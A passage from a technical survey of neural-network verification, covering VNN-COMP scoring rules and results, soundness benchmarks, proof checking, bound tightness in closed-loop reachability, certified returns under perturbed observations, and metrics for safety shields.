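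The tolerance also changes whether SobolBox's guesses helped its score. If all its wrong verdicts were false proofs, 95% of its "proved" verdicts were right under the strict rule, just above the 93.75% threshold, but only 63% were right with the tolerance.

Neither rule is clearly fairer. The strict rule can reject a genuine counterexample because of rounding on the organisers' machine, while the tolerant rule can penalise a correct proof. Suppose a property requires an output to stay below 1, and the output's true maximum is 0.9999995. The property holds, but under the tolerant rule an input that reaches this maximum counts as a counterexample because the output is within one millionth of 1. A sound verifier that proves the property therefore loses 150 points.

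*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier disputes over counterexamples. Some counterexample files lacked outputs or recorded outputs that did not match the network's, so the organisers decided to ignore the recorded outputs and run the network on the inputs.

### The 2026 rules

The 2026 competition kept the same point values but changed how it checks counterexamples. A counterexample's input must now lie exactly within the property's input set. The organisers then run the network on a CPU with fixed software versions and classify the output.

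| Result of the check | Tool that reported the violation | Tool that reported "proved" |
|---|---|---|
| The output violates the property exactly | Earns 10 points | Loses 150 points |
| The output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001 | Earns 10 points | Keeps its 10 points |
| Neither | Loses 150 points | Keeps its 10 points |

The new tolerance is 100 times larger than the one tried in 2025, but a near miss can no longer overturn a proof. This also means that two contradictory verdicts can both earn full points, which seems to have happened on a benchmark for adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported 34 of the 50 properties as proved and the other 16 as violated. Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported 17 violations, so at least one property counted as both proved and violated, yet no tool received a penalty.

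The VNN-COMP 2026 report acknowledges that the rule is a compromise. Using the same software each time makes the check repeatable, but the reference run also rounds its numbers, so it cannot show what the exact network would do.

Two other changes affect unresolved properties. A new version of the format for writing properties can describe several networks at once, or the same network applied more than once. Some tools could not read all of it, and some used the old version instead. The organisers also released their evaluation software so developers can find crashes and invalid counterexamples before submitting.

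### Results in 2026

Thirteen tools entered in 2026, compared with seven in the 2025 results. The main track had 3,373 properties in 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. These are the top five tools and two others with many wrong verdicts.

| Tool | Proved | Violated | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 2,278.6 |
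| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | 1,149.5 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | 489.3 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN left 208 properties unresolved, or 6%. Vibecheck left 265, or 8%. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it finished second without a single wrong verdict.

NeuralSAT received most of its penalties on safeNLP, a benchmark of networks that classify sentences. It solved 963 of the 1,080 properties (89%) but lost 12,900 points for 86 wrong verdicts. This left it with a total of −3,270, which the competition counts as zero. SuperSimple solved fewer properties, 823, but scored 76.2 because it left the rest unresolved.

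A verifier can give a wrong verdict even when its reasoning is sound. Agate's developer blames its wrong verdicts on a last-minute bug that made it write invalid counterexample files. Agate may have been right that many of those properties were violated, but it supplied no usable evidence. For an engineer, a false proof is usually much more dangerous than a false alarm, so papers should count them separately, but VNN-COMP's summary tables combine them.

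**Control benchmarks.** Four benchmarks in the main track concern controllers, and all four also appeared in 2025:

- **ACAS Xu** checks the turn advisories of the collision-avoidance networks.
- **cersyve** checks safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each network combines the certificate, the policy and the dynamics, and the property covers the whole bounded state space.
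- **LSNC-ReLU** checks the Lyapunov conditions for a controller of a simulated quadrotor that moves in two dimensions. A small neural network stands in for the dynamics.
- **LinearizeNN** checks whether a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft stays close to a simpler, piecewise linear one.

| Benchmark | Properties | Proved | Violated | Tools that settled every property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
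| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 3 |
| cersyve | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 80 | 68 | 12 | 2 |
| LinearizeNN | 60 | 59 | 1 | 9 |

At least two tools settled every property in each benchmark, so an unresolved result on a small controller may reflect the choice of verifier more than the policy. The tools differed most on LSNC-ReLU, where α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 properties and no other tool proved any of them.

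The smaller track added the cruise-control benchmark and two new sets of ACAS Xu properties. One set has 50 properties about whether outputs rise or fall consistently with an input, and four tools found violations of all 50.

### Tests with known answers

A false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property of a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network. The result later turned out to be unsound. Brix and colleagues trace the problem to an outside solver Marabou used, which could report that no counterexample existed when one did.

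The same benchmark produced a similar result in 2026. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN, in second place, proved 123. ACT's proofs may be correct, but the benchmark cannot confirm this because its creators had removed most of the properties with counterexamples. ACT's total also lowered the other tools' scores because it set the 100-point mark. α,β-CROWN scored 61.5, but would have scored 100 without ACT.

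Some benchmarks avoid this problem because their creators know the answers. SAT ReLU turns logic puzzles into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does, so a counterexample exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Its creator generates 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without. In 2026, four tools settled all 100 correctly. SuperSimple gave 65 correct verdicts and 14 wrong ones, and it lost more points for the wrong verdicts than it earned for the correct ones.

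*SoundnessBench* hides counterexamples in networks that otherwise look robust. The 2024 version works as follows:

1. Choose a random input, a box around it, and a point near the edge of the box.
2. Train the network to misclassify that point by a small margin, and to classify the rest of the box correctly. During training, repeated attacks search the box for other mistakes to correct.
3. Attack the finished network with much stronger searches, and discard the property if they find a counterexample.

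The benchmark contains 206 properties with hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In one network, these counterexamples were on average only 0.00026 from inputs that the network classified correctly, in a box that extended 0.5 in each direction. It also includes ordinary properties without planted counterexamples, so that developers can't assume every property is false.

The tests exposed false proofs in three verifiers. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each window of an image with its average. The two tools compute bounds with the same software library, which was written as if the window always moves by its own width. The window moved by a different distance in the test networks, so the library computed bounds for a different network without warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

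This failure also shows that comparing verifiers with each other can miss a mistake they share. SuperSimple uses the same library too, so its agreement with α,β-CROWN is weaker evidence than agreement from a separately built tool would be.

The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for all 10 hidden counterexamples in a network with tanh units and for 19 of 20 in the vision transformers. None of the verifiers reported a false proof on the ordinary ReLU networks, which are closest to typical control policies.

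A verifier that passes such a test may still be unsound, because a bug may appear only with layers or input sizes that the test leaves out. Passing also means little if the verifier leaves most properties unresolved, so the results are more informative alongside the number of true properties it proved.

Every property in the 2025 competition's version of SoundnessBench was false, and the benchmark's public description said so. The 2026 version mixed true and false properties. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, settled 59 of the 60 properties correctly and got one wrong. It scored 440 points, behind Vibecheck, which scored 530 with 53 correct verdicts. α,β-CROWN would have won the benchmark with 590 points if it had left the property it got wrong unresolved.

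### Proofs that others can check

Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by testing the counterexample that comes with it. Verifiers usually provide no evidence for a "proved" verdict, though some newer ones write out a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check.

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = ReLU(x) − 0.5x. The property is that y stays below 1. A proof can split the problem into two cases and show that a violation is impossible in each:

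- If x is at least 0, the ReLU is active and y = 0.5x. A violation needs 0.5x ≥ 1. But x ≤ 1, and multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.5x ≤ 0.5, a contradiction.
- If x is at most 0, the ReLU is inactive and y = −0.5x. A violation needs −0.5x ≥ 1. But x ≥ −1, and multiplying by −0.5 gives −0.5x ≤ 0.5, again a contradiction.

The proof file only has to record the split and the multipliers. The checker confirms that the cases cover every input, then does the multiplications. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the split, so a bug in the search cannot make the checker accept a false property.

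For larger networks, the file may need millions of entries, one for every case the verifier considered. The checker can also be wrong. If it had the same error in handling average-pooling layers as the faulty library, it would accept the same false proofs. It therefore helps to write the checker independently and use exact arithmetic.

*SoundnessBench* points out that proof production works only for the verifier it was built into, so it cannot be used to test most other tools. Kaulen and colleagues named mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition, and the organisers repeated that goal in 2026. Requiring proofs would stop tools from earning points by guessing, because a "proved" verdict would need evidence, as a "violated" verdict already does.

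## Bound tightness

Verifiers fail to prove many true properties because the bounds they compute are too loose. A bound is tight if it lies close to the true value. That value may be the edge of a network's output range, the extent of a closed-loop system's reachable set, or a quantity such as expected return or failure probability.

A network with two ReLUs is enough to show how looseness arises. Let

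y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

Let y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), where x is between −1 and 1. At least one term is always zero, so y equals |x| and its true range is [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic computes the range of each term separately and adds the results. Each term lies in [0, 1], so the computed range of y is [0, 2]. To reach 2, x would have to be 1 and −1 at once, but interval arithmetic ignores the fact that both terms depend on the same x. The computed range is therefore too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5, even though this is true.

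### Measures of tightness

| Object | Usual measure | Value for a perfect bound |
|---|---|---|
| Output range | Computed width / true width | 1 |
| Reachable set | Computed volume / true volume | 1 |
| Expected return or failure probability | Distance from the bound to the true value | 0 |

The interval bound on y has a width ratio of 2 and an excess of 1, where excess is the distance from the computed maximum to the true one. Excess is often more useful than the ratio because a property such as "y is at most 1.5" depends on only one end of the range.

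Volume ratios, like the volumes of certified regions, depend heavily on the number of dimensions. For n dimensions, the nth root of the ratio gives an average excess per dimension, which is easier to compare across systems.

The true maximum is usually unknown, but a search can put an upper limit on how loose a bound is. A search finds only attainable outputs, so the true maximum lies between the highest output found and the certified bound. Suppose a search tries x = 0.3 and x = −0.8, and the highest y it finds is 0.8. The interval bound of 2 is 1.2 higher. Because the true maximum is 1, the bound is 1 too high and the search result is 0.2 too low. An engineer who doesn't know the true maximum can conclude only that the bound is at most 1.2 too high. If the highest output found equals the bound, both equal the true maximum.

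Bounds from two verifiers can also be compared directly. If one verifier proves that y is at most 1.2 and the other that it is at most 2, the second bound is at least 0.8 too high. The comparison is valid only if both verifiers are sound, since an unsound one can easily produce the tighter bound.

### Splitting and linear relaxation

One way to tighten the bound on y is to split the input range at zero. For x between 0 and 1, the first term lies in [0, 1] and the second is zero, so y is at most 1. The same bound holds on the other half, which proves the property.

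Another way is to enclose each ReLU between straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the line through the two end points is never below the ReLU:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is (x + 1)/2 for the first term and (1 − x)/2 for the second. They sum to 1, so y is at most 1, which proves the property without splitting. The x terms cancel because the lines are functions of x, whereas the interval bounds are constants.

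Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU. If both terms use the same slope, the lower lines cancel and give y an exact lower bound of 0. If the first term uses a slope of 1 and the second a slope of 0, the lower bound is x, which can be as low as −1. Both bounds are sound, so a verifier can adjust the slopes to find the tightest one. The α in the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes.

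Linear relaxation is not always exact. For x in [−1, 1], the function ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2·ReLU(x) has a true maximum of 0.5. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1.5, and the best relaxation of the two ReLUs gives 0.75. Splitting the range at zero and relaxing each half gives 0.5.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats this combination until it settles the property:

1. Compute bounds over the current set of inputs.
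2. If the bounds prove the property there, discard the set. If a search finds a counterexample, stop and report a violation.
3. Otherwise, split the set in two and return to step 1 with each part.

A split can divide an input's range or fix one ReLU as active or inactive. In the example, both kinds of split have the same effect because both ReLUs switch at x = 0.

The bound depends on where the range is split. If a verifier using interval arithmetic splits the range at 0.2 instead of 0, the upper bound on y is 1.2 on the left piece and 1 on the right. This proves that y is at most 1.5, but not that it is at most 1.1. Halving the left piece at −0.4 proves the 1.1 limit too. A tighter bound therefore requires more pieces, and the verifier must bound each one. A better relaxation needs fewer pieces but usually takes longer on each.

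Verifiers can also shrink a piece by removing inputs for which the bound already proves the property. Suppose a piece contains inputs x from 0 to 1, the computed upper bound on the output is x + 0.5, and the property requires an output of at most 1. The bound proves the property for x up to 0.5, so only the rest of the piece needs more work. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which uses linear constraints to shrink pieces, reports over 50% fewer branches. Its tests included stability proofs for a cart-pole and a two-dimensional quadrotor over large sets of states, which existing verifiers could not complete.

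### How looseness grows over a closed loop

In a closed loop, each step starts from the set computed for the previous step, so errors can compound. For example, in a system with one state x, the policy u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x. If the next state is x − 0.5u, the true state halves at every step.

Suppose x starts between −w and w. Interval arithmetic also gives u a range of −w to w and treats it as independent of x. The next state then lies between −1.5w and 1.5w. The true range halves, while the computed one grows by half:

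| Step | True range | Computed range | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.1 | ±0.1 | 1 |
| 1 | ±0.05 | ±0.15 | 3 |
| 2 | ±0.025 | ±0.225 | 9 |
| 5 | ±0.003 | ±0.759 | 243 |

If x were a pole's lean, with a limit of 0.2094 radians, the verifier would raise a false alarm at step 2 even though the pole is settling upright. Linear bounds that keep x in the formula recover the true factor of one half if their slopes are well chosen.

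The shape of the computed set can add a second kind of looseness, called the wrapping effect. Suppose the true set is a square that turns by 45 degrees at every step. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice its area. If the verifier turns that box and encloses it in another upright box, the area doubles again, and after ten steps the box has 1,024 times the true set's area. Tilted shapes such as zonotopes, which are symmetric and have pairs of parallel sides, reduce this error but take more computation. Splitting the starting set also helps, as it did for most of VESPA's failed cart-pole proofs.

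### CLIPPER

CLIPPER applies branch and bound to the whole closed loop. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, describe how it works:

1. Link one copy of the policy and the dynamics per time step into a single graph.
2. Enclose every nonlinear part between linear bounds, including terms in the dynamics such as speed × cos(heading).
3. Compute a box of reachable states for each step from the box before it.
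4. Where a box fails the safety or goal check, compute it again with linear bounds that run back to the starting state, so that repeated variables can cancel.
5. Where bounds are still too loose, split the problem at the point with the largest estimated improvement. This may be a ReLU or a state at any step, including the middle of the execution.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the 12 neural-network control problems of the ARCH-COMP 2025 competition. They converted each problem to discrete time with Euler's method, which assumes the rate of change stays constant during a step. The other tools ran on the same converted problems.

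A tool "solved" a problem if it produced a usable reachable set. CLIPPER solved ten, CORA eight, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four. Random simulation showed that four of the specifications were false for the converted systems, by finding executions that entered an unsafe state or were not in the goal region at any step. No sound tool can prove these four, so the count of solved problems includes sets that do not prove the specification. CLIPPER proved six specifications, CORA five, immrax three and CROWN-Reach one.

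The false specifications are for a single pendulum, an airplane and two controllers of a cart on a spring (TORA). The conversion may have made at least the single-pendulum specification false, since three tools proved that property for the original system in the 2026 competition.

The next table gives times in seconds for seven of the problems. A dash means the tool failed or its set was too loose.

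| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | Smallest final set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU controller | 0.7 | 2.0 | – | 6.1 | CORA |
| TORA, sigmoid controller (false) | 0.3 | 17.3 | 0.8 | 12.7 | CORA |
| Unicycle | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | CORA |
| Airplane (false) | 14.6 | – | – | 61.1 | immrax |
| Attitude control | 3.5 | – | 2.4 | 20.0 | CROWN-Reach |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 865.1 | 265.1 | – | – | CLIPPER |
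| Robot navigation, robust controller | 105.5 | 7.4 | – | – | CORA |

CORA had the smallest final set on six of the 12 problems, CLIPPER on two, and immrax and CROWN-Reach on one each. CLIPPER was often the fastest tool but seldom produced the tightest bounds. Akinwande and colleagues attribute much of the difference in tightness to CLIPPER reporting axis-aligned boxes while CORA uses zonotopes. In the unicycle and navigation problems, the vehicle turns, which rotates the reachable set, and CLIPPER needs many splits to offset the wrapping effect.

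The comparison may be unfair to CROWN-Reach. The tool has no discrete-time mode, so the researchers had to change its source code. The changed version failed on both navigation problems, which the original had solved in continuous time.

Two further experiments measured how much longer tighter bounds take to compute. On the unicycle, CLIPPER's relaxation of the dynamics took 12.4 seconds, while a more detailed one took 88 seconds and gave a set with less than a third of the volume. The other experiment limited CLIPPER to 96 pieces and compared splitting states at any step with splitting only the starting set. Splitting at any step took 25% longer on the unicycle and 15% longer on attitude control, and reduced the final volume by 27% and 40%, respectively. Because the two systems have four and six dimensions, these reductions make the sets only about 8% narrower per dimension.

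CLIPPER never split a ReLU on these problems. The controllers are small, and most of the looseness in the bounds came from the dynamics, so a tighter bound on the network alone would have helped little.

### Certified return under disturbed observations

Some methods bound a policy's return when its observations are wrong. At every step, an attacker or a faulty sensor may shift the observation by a distance of up to ε without changing the true state. The certificate is a lower bound on the return under the worst such shifts.

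*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) obtains such bounds by smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation before the policy uses it. A small shift in the observations can then change the distribution of returns only slightly. The certificate applies to this noisy policy, which may have lower returns than the original.

Their first bound is on the average return over H steps:

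average return under attack ≥ average return without attack − (J_max − J_min) × √(2/π) × ε√H / σ,

where J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest possible returns. Suppose cart-pole returns range from 0 to 500 over 500 steps, with σ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01. Without an attack, 90% of the noisy executions last all 500 steps and the rest last 300, so the average is 480. The formula subtracts 446 and certifies an average of only 34.

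Their second bound is on a percentile. The pth percentile under attack is at least the p′th percentile without one, where

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√H / σ)

and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For the median, p = 50% and p′ is about 13%. In the example, the 13th percentile without an attack is 500, so the median under attack is also 500.

The same idea can give a much better bound on the average return. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) bounds the probability that the return reaches each threshold, then adds up these bounds. In the example, every execution reaches 300, and without an attack 90% reach 500. Under attack, at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) − 1.118) ≈ 56.5% still reach 500, so the average is at least 300 + 200 × 0.565 = 413.

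| Method | Quantity | Certified lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| First CROP bound | Average return | 34 |
| CAMP | Average return | 413 |
| Second CROP bound | Median return | 500 |

All three bounds apply to the same policy and executions. The bound of 34 is at least 379 too low, because 413 is also a valid lower bound on the average. The median bound is not comparable with the other two, and it gives no information about the executions that fail early.

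These calculations treat the percentages as exact, but in practice they come from samples, and allowing for sampling error loosens the bound further. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) replaces the estimated percentile with a lower confidence limit for this reason. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use a correction of

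K × √( ln(2/α) / 2M ),

where K is the range of the sampled quantity, M is the number of executions and 1 − α is the confidence level. For an average of returns between 0 and 500 at 99% confidence, the correction is 26 steps with 1,000 executions and 8 with 10,000.

For its third bound, CROP averages the Q-values over noise at each state, instead of averaging over whole executions, and computes how far the observation can move before the action might change. It then follows every sequence of actions that shifts of size ε could cause and takes the lowest return. This works only in a deterministic environment, and the number of sequences can grow quickly. If ε is too small to change any action, the bound equals the ordinary return.

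Wu and colleagues checked tightness by attacking the policies with a gradient-based search. On the Atari games Freeway and Pong, no attack pushed the return below a certified bound. The percentile bound was much closer to the attacked returns than the average bound was. The third bound equaled the attacked return over a wide range of ε, so both values were exact there, but on Pong it gave useful guarantees only for small shifts.

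Some policies earned the same return under attack but had very different certified returns. The policy with the lower certified return may have a looser bound, or it may have a weakness that the attack missed. The gap between the certified return and the return under attack doesn't show which explanation is correct.

A two-sided bound is more informative than a one-sided bound because neither end can be further from the true expected return than the width of the interval. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (2023) certifies both an upper and a lower bound on expected return. On cart-pole and a small test system, the certified bounds closely enclosed the simulated returns.

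A lower bound can rise because the policy is better, even if the bound is no tighter. Li and colleagues trained policies with different levels of risk aversion, meaning a penalty for variable returns. In lunar lander, the certified bound rose as risk aversion increased, then fell at the highest level. They explain the pattern with the example of a machine that wears out. A risk-averse policy repairs the machine earlier, so a small error in the observed wear is less likely to change the decision. If the policy repairs far too early, the extra cost outweighs this benefit. Both effects come from the policy's behavior and can occur without the bound moving closer to the true value.

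### Bounds on failure probability

If a policy or its environment behaves randomly, a verifier can bound the probability of failure instead of proving that failure is impossible. Bacci and Parker did this in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) for controllers that sometimes repeat an action by mistake. They group states into boxes and build a finite model of the transitions between them. A model checker then computes the model's highest failure probability, which is an upper bound on the real controller's failure probability.

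*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the method to policies that choose actions at random. The action probabilities vary between states in the same box, so each transition has a range of probabilities. Suppose a car brakes with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98 in one box, and any missed braking causes a crash. The model checker must assume the worst case, 0.90. Over seven steps, this gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.90⁷ ≈ 52% on the crash probability, but if the car only visits states where the braking probability is 0.98, the true value is about 13%. Splitting the box narrows the range of probabilities.

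The cruise-control results, for a horizon of seven steps, show how much the bound depends on the verifier's settings. "Spread" is the widest range of action probabilities allowed in one group of states, and "merging" means the verifier replaces a new group with an older one that contains it.

| Shape | Spread | Merging | Bound on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 62% | 29 min |
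| Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 12% | 30 min |
| Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 17% | 64 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 7.8% | 60 min |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 3.1% | 152 min |

The true probability is at most 3.1%, so the bound of 62% is at least 20 times the true probability. Changing the shape from rectangles to octagons removed most of this error and took one extra minute. Reducing the bound from 12% to 3.1% took five times as long.

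For a bouncing ball that a paddle must keep in motion, octagons gave an upper bound of zero on the probability of failure over 20 steps, which proves that failure is impossible in that time. Rectangles with merging gave a bound of 63%, which is therefore entirely due to looseness. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attributes this looseness to a few very large groups of states that absorbed most of the others and overlapped the unsafe region. The verifier's splitting rule measured the looseness of the bounds on the policy's action probabilities, not the looseness of the final bound. Those probabilities varied little inside the large groups, so the verifier did not split them.

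A certified bound that covers the worst starting state can look looser than it is when compared with a simulation that averages over all starting states. Suppose the bound on the failure probability is 3.1%, and 150 of 10,000 simulated executions fail. The estimate is 1.5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.3% to 1.7%, so the bound seems to be about twice the true value. But if executions from the worst state fail 3% of the time, the bound is nearly exact. The simulated executions should therefore begin from the state with the highest bound.

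Bacci proposes measuring precision with a certified lower bound on the failure probability, which would avoid simulation. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) uses barrier certificates to compute both upper and lower bounds when an ordinary safety proof fails.

For small finite models, a model checker can compute the exact probability. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) does this by modeling only the states and actions that the policy can reach. In a grid world with two moving obstacles, the policy collides within 100 steps with probability 0.84. A model that allows any action, regardless of the policy, gives an upper bound of 1. Computing the exact probability took 1,325 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the upper bound.

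A shortcut that always takes the policy's most probable action evaluates a different policy, so its result is not a bound on the original policy's collision probability. In a test on a climbing game, the shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the original policy's was 1.

### When tighter is not better

A verifier proves a single property if its bound exceeds the true value by no more than the margin, which is the distance between the true value and the limit. Tightening the bound further does not change the result. In the two-ReLU example, the margin is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The bound from interval arithmetic exceeds the true value by 1, so the proof fails. After the badly placed split at 0.2, the excess is 0.2 and the proof succeeds. The exact bound from the linear relaxation gives the same verdict.

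A very crude bound can outperform a sophisticated one. Akinwande and colleagues also studied an emergency braking system with a camera. An earlier study had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 unresolved. The CLIPPER team settled 1,116 of these. They could settle 1,105 by ignoring the network, assuming that the brakes are never applied, and checking that drag alone stops the car in time. Computing the network's bounds one step at a time settled 44 cells, and bounding several steps together settled 9, with some overlap between the methods. The other 2,752 cells have smaller margins or real failures, and tighter bounds might settle some of them.

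Comparing tightness between policies is even riskier. In cart-pole, a policy that always pushes left has a perfectly tight output range, but it drops the pole. Training a policy to be easy to bound can make its output more constant and reduce its reward, but this isn't inevitable. When Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik trained policies for proofs covering many time steps, the loss of reward was large only on lane following.

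Suppose one policy has a certified return of 300 under disturbed observations, 310 under the strongest known attack and 320 in normal use. A second has 280, 440 and 490. The first has a much tighter bound, since its certified return is 10 below its return under attack, compared with 160 for the second. If the application needs a guaranteed return of 250, both policies qualify and the second is the better choice. If it needs 290, only the first qualifies for now. The second policy's true worst case lies somewhere between 280 and 440, so computing a tighter bound for it may be more useful than training the first further.

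## Shield interventions and running cost

Instead of verifying a network, engineers can put a verified shield around it. The shield checks each action that the network proposes and replaces any action it cannot show to be safe. If the proof is correct and the environment model is accurate, the combined system never violates its specification, however bad the network is. A good shield and a clumsy one can therefore both have a violation frequency of zero. Other measures tell them apart:

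- **Intervention rate:** replaced actions divided by all decisions.
- **Share of necessary interventions:** interventions that prevented a violation, divided by all interventions.
- **Reward lost to the shield:** the network's expected return alone minus its expected return with the shield.
- **Overhead:** the extra computing time per decision.

Whether an intervention was necessary depends on what would have controlled the system afterwards. Suppose the network pushes a cart the wrong way while the pole leans slightly. If a good controller took over at the next step, it could still keep the pole from falling, so the shield could have waited. If the network stayed in control and kept pushing the wrong way, the pole would have fallen without the intervention. A simulator can test the second case by copying the state, switching the shield off and letting the network continue.

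Some shields remove unsafe actions before the policy chooses, as the action masks in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) do, which leaves no overrides to count. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts an interference in such cases if the shield forbids the action the policy would have chosen without restrictions. With continuous actions, a steering correction of 0.1 degrees counts the same as one of 30 degrees. *Follow the STARs* (2025) uses a shielding cost, which measures how much the shield changes the policy's choices.

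### Two shields with no violations

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 trips of up to 100 decisions each. Without a shield, it collides on 50 trips, each time because of one bad action. The reward is 100 for a successful trip and 0 for a collision. Each action the shield replaces reduces the reward by 2 because the robot takes a detour.

| | No shield | Precise shield | Cautious shield |
|---|---|---|---|
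| Collisions | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions | – | 60 | 2,000 |
| Necessary interventions | – | 50 | 50 |
| Share necessary | – | 83% | 2.5% |
| Average return | 95 | 99.88 | 96 |

Both shields raise the average return, so the net reward lost to each is negative. But unnecessary interventions reduce the return by 3.9 per trip with the cautious shield, compared with 0.02 with the precise one. Loose bounds are a common cause of these interventions, because many safe actions can't be proven safe with them.

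### A verified program as a shield

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, built shields out of simple programs that imitate the network. For a pendulum with angle η and angular velocity ω, the method works like this:

1. Choose a simple form for the program, such as action = a·η + b·ω.
2. Run the program in simulation and adjust a and b by random search. The score rewards actions close to the network's and heavily penalises unsafe states. One search produced −12.05η − 5.87ω.
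3. Search for a barrier certificate, here a polynomial E, to prove that the program keeps the system safe. The states where E ≤ 0 form an invariant set.
4. If the search fails, shrink the set of starting states around one point and return to step 2. Add further programs until their invariant sets cover every starting state.

At each step, the shield predicts the next state under the network's action. If that state lies in the invariant set, the network acts. Otherwise the program acts, which keeps the system inside the set.

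Zhu and colleagues tested 15 control tasks, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. In seven tasks the network never failed and the shield never intervened. These are the other eight:

| Task | Failures without shield | Interventions | Overhead | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
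| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Lane keeping | 36 | 64 | 8.65% | 375.3 | 643.5 |
| Platoon of 4 cars | 8 | 8 | 3.17% | 7.6 | 9.6 |
| Platoon of 8 cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

The shields prevented all the failures, and even on the oscillator they replaced only 1.9% of the network's actions. The program alone took 1.3 to 3.5 times as long to settle as the shielded network, which is a good reason to keep the network. The paper doesn't give settling times for the unshielded network, so the performance lost to the shield is unknown.

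The ratio of interventions to failures doesn't show how many interventions were necessary. The eight-car platoon had 27 interventions per failure, but all the interventions happened in unsafe states. The network proposed another unsafe action after each correction, so the shield intervened several times before the cars reached a state the network could handle. On the oscillator, 74% of interventions prevented an unsafe decision, and the other 24,000 or so did not. Zhu and colleagues explain that the heavy penalty for unsafe states made the program favour safety over resembling the network.

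The seven tasks without interventions still had overheads of 2% to 9%, because the shield checks every decision. The cost of a check depends on the polynomial. In a separate experiment on self-driving, raising its maximum degree from 4 to 8 cut interventions by 4%, from 128,851 to 123,671, but raised the overhead from 6.97% to 26.85%. With four state variables, a full polynomial has 70 terms at degree 4 and 495 at degree 8. The pendulum has only two variables, so the number of terms grows from 15 to 45. There, interventions fell by 24% and the overhead rose only from 7.82% to 8.79%. (Intervention counts in this experiment are far higher than in the main table, so the two sets are not comparable.)

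### What a low count can mean

A shield may intervene rarely, either because the policy is safe or because the shield permits too much. *Towards Responsible AI* describes the extreme case, a "transparent" shield that never interferes with any policy and so generally fails to enforce the specification.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured both the share of actions a shield allowed and the risk that remained. In a power-management task, an agent trained only for reward had a 47.9% probability of reaching a bad state. One shield blocked an action only if it raised the minimum achievable risk by more than a set amount. It allowed every action, so the risk stayed at 47.9%. A classical shield, which here blocked any action that added risk, allowed 77% of actions and cut the risk to zero. A comparison based only on intervention counts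 would therefore favor the first shield, even though it did not reduce the risk.

A high intervention count can be just as misleading. In a corridor with slippery cells, another agent fell into a pit with probability 12.5%, already within the 20% limit, yet the classical shield allowed only 2% of its actions. Heck and colleagues also built a shield from logged decisions, adding a decision to the allowed list only if the worst behaviour the list then permitted stayed within the limit. This shield allowed 96.8% of the actions.

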